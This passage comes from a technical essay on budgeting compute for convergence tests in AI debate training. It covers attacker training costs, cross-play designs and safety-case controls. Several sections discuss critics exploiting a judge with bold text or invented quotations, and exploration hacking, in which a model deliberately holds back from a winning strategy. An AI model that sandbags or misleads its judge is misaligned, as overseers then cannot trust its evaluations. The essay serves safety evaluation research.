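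Suppose an attacker's gain follows such a curve, gain = 15 / (1 + (50/steps)²), which approaches 15 points and reaches half of that after 50 steps. The table assumes a cost of $2.50 per training step and uses the sample sizes needed to detect a difference with 80% power when questions are not paired.

| Training steps | Training cost | Gain | Games per critic to detect it | Cost of those games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
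| 10 | $25 | 0.6 points | 118,000 | $610 |
| 20 | $50 | 2.1 points | 9,200 | $48 |
| 50 | $125 | 7.5 points | 700 | $4 |
| 100 | $250 | 12 points | 270 | $1 |

Training the attacker for only 10 steps saves $225, but distinguishing its gain from zero then takes $610 worth of games. Stopping after 20 to 50 steps is a better compromise in this example, but a developer can't know the shape of the curve beforehand.

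Fitting a curve to the early results doesn't reliably show how much a longer run would gain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fit the observed scores about equally well but predicted different later scores. The more accurate of the two varied between training runs and benchmarks. The gain a short run has reached is a lower bound on the best response's gain, whereas an extrapolated gain is a forecast that can be too high or too low.

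**Reusing an attacker** on other checkpoints requires only new games. Playing one trained critic against 20 proposers, with 400 games each, costs about $21. Every gain is a valid bound for that proposer, but the bound is usually looser for proposers less like the one the critic trained against. A falling gain could therefore mean that later proposers are stronger or only that they are different. Dewey and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training new attackers for every copy of Solly.

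A compromise is to continue training the same attacker for a few steps at each checkpoint. With 100 steps at one checkpoint and 20 at each of the other 19, testing all 20 checkpoints would cost up to $1,200, compared with $5,000 for 20 separate attackers. The attacker can carry useful tactics forward, but it may get stuck on tactics that worked earlier.

Attackers can also share training data. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, collected one set of games between the current players and used it to train a best response for every player. In Leduc poker, this method, supplemented by occasional separately trained responses, was nearly as accurate as training every response separately and used far fewer games.

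For debate, the original training log could supply such a data set without extra compute. But it contains only the old critics' critiques, so a new attacker would learn little about strategies those critics never tried. The attacker's estimated reward could also be too high, because the log has no data to correct an overestimate for an untried critique. The estimate isn't a lower bound until the attacker has achieved it in new games.

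Smaller models can reduce the price much further. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project that used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. A small attacker can sometimes exploit a much larger target. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapter, and it learned to exploit a frozen 120-billion-parameter model. A similar attack failed against an agent they had trained to resist exploitation.

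Their games were social dilemmas, in which the larger model cooperated too readily and fixed rules determined the payoffs. Beating a proposer in debate, however, may require finding a subtle mathematical error, which a small model often can't do. It might still learn to sway the judge with bold text or invented quotations. Its gain is a valid bound, but it probably reflects the judge's weaknesses more than the proposer's mistakes.

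### When the attacker does not improve

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a flat learning curve. The critic's reward levelled off early in their main debate runs, and they wanted to know whether the critic had unused ability. They trained only the critic, on solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and used the answer key to reward it in two ways. One version rewarded the critic for correctly classifying the solution as right or wrong, and the other rewarded it for convincing the usual frozen judge of the true verdict.

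The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on validation questions. When it had to convince the judge, its reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments may have rarely changed the judge's initial verdict, but they do not establish the cause.

This didn't measure exploitability, because the critic earned nothing for beating a correct solution. A best response would win every vote it could, including by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues think pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots is considerably easier to learn than convincing the judge of the truth. The slow progress therefore doesn't show that the proposer was hard to exploit, only that a model can have the knowledge an attack requires and still make little progress when the reward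 depends on a judge.

Noise and stubbornness would affect a convergence diagnostic differently. Suppose the judge votes for the proposer 80% of the time after one critique and 70% after a better one. With eight votes on each, the better critique gets a higher reward in 57% of comparisons, the same reward in 21% and a lower one in 22%. Despite this noise, training still moves in the right direction on average, so a longer run or more votes should eventually reveal the gain.

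If the judge instead votes for the proposer 99% of the time whatever the critic writes, all 64 votes on a group of eight critiques agree 53% of the time. The algorithm learns nothing from those groups, and in the other groups the differences in votes between critiques are due to chance. But if no critique can influence the judge, the critic has nothing to gain, and the flat curve is correct. The proposer could be at its equilibrium strategy in a game that does little to reward honesty.

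The remaining explanation is that the learner is weak, which a control run can test. A developer could train an attacker with the same settings against an early proposer that later critics are known to beat. If the attacker doesn't improve even against that proposer, its failure against the final one means very little. Success would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the chess attackers also beat an early target before failing against later ones. A stricter control would plant a known weakness in the final proposer, such as a particular kind of algebra mistake in 5% of its solutions, and check whether the attacker learns to exploit it. Each control takes about as much compute as training another attacker.

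Exploration hacking is harder to rule out because the attacker can find the winning strategy but avoids trying it. The frozen-proposer check in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore works only if the critic makes a full effort. This is especially concerning when both roles share one set of weights, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, because any tendency to hold back could affect both the proposer and the critic.

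In the frozen-solution experiment, the critic classified solutions well but rarely won with that knowledge. A critic that held back would also produce this pattern, but noise or a judge that was hard to persuade could explain it just as well. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that a critic with a built-in habit of deferring on one topic unlearned it slowly when trained against a frozen opponent that lied, and more slowly still under weaker judges.

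Training a second attacker from an unrelated model makes it less likely that both attackers avoid the same strategy, but the second may be less capable, as may a trusted model used for sampling. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that reliable guarantees will require new methods for examining a model's internals. One of their early ideas is to use the structure of the weights to find out whether some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward.

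## Dividing a fixed budget among the diagnostics

A developer might test for convergence to choose between two debate protocols, decide when to stop a run, or support a safety case. Each decision needs different evidence, which costs from about $2 to more than $2,000 for the small players in the earlier estimates. Unless stated otherwise, costs in this section assume 0.32 cents per evaluation game, including a one-token verdict from an 8-billion-parameter judge.

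### What each decision requires

To choose between protocols, a developer only needs to know which one improves the proposer more. If neither protocol is the default, the developer can pick the one with the higher accuracy, without a significance test. When the true difference is 5 percentage points, about 330 games per protocol give a 90% chance of picking the better one, for about $2 in total. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would take about 1,570 games per protocol. The games are a small part of the expense because each protocol needs its own $250 training run. Different random seeds could also reverse the order of the protocols.

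Best-of-n sampling can rule out some protocols before anyone trains on them. Arcadia Alignment regards a positive best-of-n result as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with a protocol. If that is right, a negative result is informative, whereas a failed attack on a trained player shows very little. But Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate emerged during training, so a protocol that shows no benefit at best-of-10 might still work. Clear judge hacking at best-of-10 is a better reason to drop a protocol than the lack of a benefit.

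Stopping a run requires evidence of a plateau, which is harder to get than evidence of a difference. With few games, almost any two checkpoints look equally good. The developer has to show that any recent improvement is smaller than some limit, such as 3 points over ten steps. If the true improvement is zero, this takes about 3,430 games in each cell:

games per cell = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / 0.03²

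Three pairings cover both roles: the current proposer against the current critic, the current critic against the proposer from ten steps earlier, and the current proposer against the critic from ten steps earlier. Together they cost about $33. A few hundred games against much older opponents would cost another dollar or two and help avoid mistaking a cycle for a plateau.

This test is more useful when stopping late does more harm. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer can't identify the best stopping point without correct answers to check against. But if other debate runs hold their accuracy as well as theirs did, stopping late mainly wastes compute, and a plateau test is less useful than it would be for the single-player baseline.

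A safety case needs a bound on what a strong attacker could gain, and failed attacks don't directly provide one, however many there are. The developer can only argue that the attackers would probably have found a serious weakness if one existed. Training three critics and three proposers for 50 steps each would cost about $700. To show with 95% confidence that the method finds a certain kind of planted weakness at least 80% of the time, the developer would need it to succeed in all 14 of 14 control runs, since 0.8^14 is just under 5%. At $120 per run, the controls add about $1,700. The total of about $2,400 is nearly ten times the cost of the original training, and the controls cover only critics and the kind of weakness that the developer planted.

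The word "strong" also needs a stated budget. The evaluation group METR (2026) notes that a benchmark score at a high level of spending isn't well defined if the score never levels off. METR's alternative is to fix a target score and report the lowest spending that reaches it, much like the training-steps measure that Timbers and colleagues suggested. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare such measures to the "work factor" in computer security, which is the effort an adversary must spend to break a system.

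In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the system continues to train during deployment, so its players may find new strategies after the initial tests. This suggests giving an attacker at least as many training steps as the players will take before the next round of tests. The sketch also has a separate "checker" version of the model, trained until it converges with exploration guarantees, assess each research paper the system produces. Under such a plan, convergence diagnostics keep using compute for as long as the system is in use.

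### Why the cheap attacks come first

If a prompted critic lowers the proposer's win rate by 10 points and the developer would reject the checkpoint for a loss of 5, the developer doesn't need to train a critic as well. If the prompted critic lowers the win rate by less than 5 points, the developer still needs to train one.

Suppose a cheap attack costs c, an expensive one costs C, and the cheap one has a probability p of settling the matter. Running the cheap attack first costs c + (1 − p)C on average, compared with C for the expensive attack alone. The cheap attack is therefore worth trying whenever

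p > c / C

A best-of-10 critic costs about $4 with its judge, and a critic trained for 50 steps costs about $124 including its final test. Running the best-of-10 critic first saves money on average if it has more than a 3% chance of finding a gap large enough to make the training unnecessary.

The same reasoning gives an order for any two attacks A and B. Starting with A costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B on average, and starting with B costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. Starting with A costs less if p_A/c_A is greater than p_B/c_B, so the developer should start with the attack that has the highest chance of success per dollar.

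The developer should revise these probabilities after every failure. If best-of-10 sampling fails, best-of-50 becomes less likely to succeed, because both draw on the critiques the model already tends to write. A prompt that describes a new tactic may then be a better use of the next few dollars, even if it initially had a lower chance of success.

Benchmark designers use a similar order. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes Flash-HELM, a procedure that tests every model with little compute and reserves detailed measurements for the best candidates. It grew out of the finding that HELM, a large collection of language tests, gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less compute. A developer with several checkpoints could likewise use low-compute attacks to eliminate some of them and train attackers only against the rest. But Flash-HELM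 is meant only to rank models, and a checkpoint that survives the low-compute attacks may still be highly exploitable.

Finding an exploit with prompts alone saves the most compute when the developer only wants to accept or reject a checkpoint. If the developer plans to repair the players next, training an attacker may still be worth the compute, because it can reveal tactics that the prompts missed.

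### When a test is worth its price

A test has no value if every possible result would lead to the same decision. Otherwise, a developer should run it when

probability that the result changes the decision × loss avoided > price of the test

Suppose the developer plans to spend $5,000 on further training from the final checkpoint, and a serious weakness in the proposer would waste all of it. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance of such a weakness and that a 50-step critic would find it 60% of the time. The critic then has a 12% chance of preventing a $5,000 loss, so running it is worth $600, well above its $124 cost.

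Now suppose prompted attackers, which would have found the weakness 30% of the time, have already failed. The chance that it exists falls from 20% to 15%:

0.20 × 0.70 / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) = 0.15

If the trained critic would still find the weakness 60% of the time, its value falls to about $450. In practice, its value would probably fall further, because weaknesses that prompts miss are likely to be harder for a trained critic to find too.

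Suppose the players and attackers are the same as before, but the checkpoint is only an experiment. A weakness would then mean repeating a $250 run, a loss 20 times smaller than before. The trained critic is worth about $22 in this case, and the developer should skip it unless the aim is to study the diagnostic itself.

The rule also applies to stopping training early. Suppose that after 50 of 100 steps, the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that training has reached a plateau. The $33 test detects a plateau 80% of the time, and stopping would save $125. The expected saving is 0.4 × 0.8 × $125 = $40, only $7 more than the test costs, before allowing for the chance of stopping a run that was still improving. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the test would cost about $1,750 without the judge, but the expected saving would be about $3,500.

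False alarms also change decisions, so the developer should subtract their expected harm from a test's estimated value. A replay on new questions keeps that harm low. Judging tests one at a time can undervalue a combination. For example, if a developer would delay deployment only after two different attackers had succeeded, the two attacks could change the decision together but not separately.

For a safety case, the possible loss may be so large that almost any amount of compute seems justified. What matters most then is how likely a diagnostic is to change the decision, and that probability can be close to zero. For example, if an attacker deliberately avoids the winning strategy, training it longer won't change the decision. The developer would do better to spend the compute on controls with planted weaknesses, or on an attacker from an unrelated model, than on extending the same attack.

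### A plan for the $250 run

The table divides a diagnostics budget of $250, equal to the estimated cost of the training run. The developer saves a checkpoint every five steps, which gives 20 checkpoints for each role. "Detects" means finding an effect of the listed size with 80% power.

| Diagnostic | Cost | Smallest effect it detects | What stays unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs at every step | No new games | A 5-point change in win rate between two blocks of ten steps | Opponents that training never produced |
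| Four prompted attackers, two for each role | $19 | A gain of 6 points | Tactics that nobody described, and skills that a prompt can't provide |
| Cross-play at offsets 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, with 50 games per cell | $31 | An average difference of 6 points between neighbours and 11 points between checkpoints 13 apart | Opponents from outside the run, and changes between saved checkpoints |
| A critic trained for 50 steps against the final proposer | $124 | A gain of 6 points | Better proposers, other random seeds, and strategies that take longer to learn |
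| Reserve | $76 | Depends on its use | |

The logs can show a smaller change than the other diagnostics because ten steps contain 5,120 games. Since questions repeat, these games are equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones. Reading a few dozen transcripts from each block adds no compute and can reveal tactics to put into the attackers' prompts.

Each prompted attacker plays 1,000 games. Another 1,000 games between the current players provide a baseline, and the best attacker plays a final 1,000 on new questions to remove the selection bias. An automated search over 50 prompts would cost about $17 more, which the reserve could cover.

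With 50 games per cell, each win rate in cross-play has a margin of error of ±14 points, so individual cells are nearly useless. Instead, at each offset, the developer compares the proposer's average win rate when it is the later player with its average when the critic is. For the sine-wave cycle described earlier, these averages differ by 16 points at an offset of 13, with the older player ahead. The design would probably detect that cycle, but it could miss a cycle half as strong.

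The trained critic takes half of the budget. It starts from the latest critic and trains on the whole batch of 512 games per step. The plan trains a critic rather than a proposer because Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend keeping the critic close to a best response. It tests the proposer's possible gain only through prompts and old checkpoints, so a developer who needs an estimate of total exploitability would have to train a proposer as well.

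Holding back $76 of the $250 lets the developer follow up the most suspicious result. If the critic's gain is still rising after 50 steps, the reserve pays for about 30 more. If cross-play suggests that old critics are starting to win again, it pays for nearly 24,000 more games in the relevant cells.

If the prompted attackers have a 15% chance of finding a problem serious enough to reject the checkpoint, and cross-play has a 10% chance when they fail, the plan costs about $140 on average instead of $174, excluding the reserve. The order in the table follows the rule above, since the prompted attackers have the highest chance of success per dollar.

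Using the whole budget for cross-play would allow about 400 games per cell and lower the smallest detectable difference between neighbours from 6 points to about 2, but every opponent would still come from the original run. The developer could instead use it all on attackers, which would be enough for two 50-step critics, but would then learn little about whether the players had cycled earlier in training.

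The plan would also provide little information about differences between subjects. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed to make one model produce harmful text varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. A proposer might likewise be weak in geometry and strong in algebra. With 1,000 games spread evenly over five subjects, each attacker could detect only gains of at least 14 points in any one subject.

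The cost of the judge can change all of these figures. If the run used long verdicts, one vote per game would add about $100 and bring the plan to $275 before any reserve. Eight votes per game would add about $800. The same judge would have added $970 to the training run, so a developer who used it in training would presumably have a larger budget for diagnostics.

### How the costs scale

The number of games needed for cross-play and prompted attackers depends on the precision the developer wants, not on the length of the training run. Together, these two diagnostics cost about $50, or 20% of the cost of the $250 run. If the run lasted 1,000 steps and cost $2,500, the same $50 would be 2%. But the 20 checkpoints would then be 50 steps apart, so a cycle between them would be easier to miss.

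Saving more checkpoints adds little to the cost of cross-play. With 40 checkpoints per role and offsets extended to 21 and 34, the design has 506 cells instead of 196. But each diagonal also has more cells to average, so 25 games per cell give roughly the same precision for neighbouring checkpoints, and the total rises from $31 to $40. The cost of trained attackers can't be reduced this way, and training a separate 50-step critic for each of 20 checkpoints would cost about $2,500, ten times as much as the original run.

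The chess experiments by Timbers and colleagues suggest that trained attackers may also need more steps as the target improves. If an attacker always needs half as many steps as the original run, its share of the training compute stays about the same however long the run is. If it can start from the latest critic and find the main weaknesses in 50 steps, its share shrinks as the run gets longer.

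Larger models make both training and testing more expensive. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the plan would cost about $10,700 without the judge or the reserve, a little under half the cost of the $22,000 training run. The share is also about half for the small players. The number of games stays the same because the sampling error of a win rate doesn't depend on the size of the players. Long private reasoning, however, raises that share because it makes evaluation games more expensive relative to training games.

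Other areas of AI evaluation already have this problem. According to a Hugging Face article, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks once. Repeating every test eight times to measure reliability would raise the cost to about $320,000. According to the same article, testing all 2,464 checkpoints of small language models released by the Pythia project could cost more than the original training.

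Compute is harder to save on more demanding tests. Hugging Face estimates that it can be reduced by 100 to 200 times for fixed questions and 2 to 3.5 times for agents, but finds no general method for evaluations that involve training. The Well, one such evaluation for scientific simulations, needs 80 training runs of 12 hours each to assess one model design. Training six attackers against each of 20 debate checkpoints would take 120 runs. Subsampling can further reduce compute for the half of the plan that already uses less, but it does little to reduce compute for the trained critic.

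Some of the largest costs don't recur with every run. Once a developer has used 14 controls to show that an attack method works, that result may hold for similar runs, but a new judge or a much stronger proposer would require new controls. The developer can also test the next proposer with prompts that worked against an earlier one, for about $3 per 1,000 games.

### What developers have published

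No developer has published a compute budget for convergence tests. The available figures cover other safety work and are measured against different totals, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The monitors check for actions such as unauthorized access and data theft, and don't test whether training has reached an equilibrium. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. The figure therefore can't be converted into a share of OpenAI's spending.

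Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. The estimate covers all safety work at one company for one week.

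Academic and nonprofit researchers have published more useful cost figures for individual experiments, such as Arcadia Alignment's $500 per question for a full tree of debates. If developers also reported the number of games per cell, the votes per game and the compute spent on attackers, outsiders could judge how large a gap a diagnostic might have missed.

### A fixed share or whatever the claim demands

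One way to set the budget is to reserve a fixed share of training compute. The published arguments for this concern safety work in general. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) calls for companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to the post, specific commitments with concrete triggers are achievable and would set a precedent for stricter ones. The 25% figure comes from the share of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety.

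Fixing the share in advance also protects testing from other demands. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who face soaring compute costs and, in some cases, much less time before a release. A developer that waits until after training to decide on diagnostics may find the chips busy and the launch date close.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for committing compute in advance. In its economic model, an AI company following one of the constant-share rules tested loses little by committing compute before it knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. But Gan models research that builds lasting knowledge, which favours spending early. A convergence diagnostic tests particular weights, and its results go out of date as those weights change, so most of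 its budget belongs near the end of the run.

A team that is promised a share of computing power may not receive it. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the company never fulfilled the pledge and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

The stronger objection is that a fixed share pays for very different evidence in different runs. A 20% share of the $250 run is $50, which covers the prompted attackers and cross-play but not a trained critic. The same share of a run ten times longer is $500, enough for the whole plan and two more critics. The claim about equilibrium could be identical for both runs, and the shorter run might well be further from equilibrium.

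Basing the budget on the claim avoids this mismatch, but the compute required can be unlimited, because adding attackers always provides some evidence without proving that a stronger one would fail. A developer short of compute could also weaken the claim until it matched the tests already done. To prevent that, the developer should write down before training what gain would count as a failure, how much compute the attackers will have, and which controls the attackers must pass.

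The claim should determine how much testing is necessary, and reserving a share of the budget can ensure that the compute is available. If the reserve is too small for the tests the claim requires, the developer should find more compute, or make a weaker claim and restrict deployment accordingly. If compute is left over after the tests, using it for more games between the same checkpoints would meet the target share but add almost nothing to the safety case.
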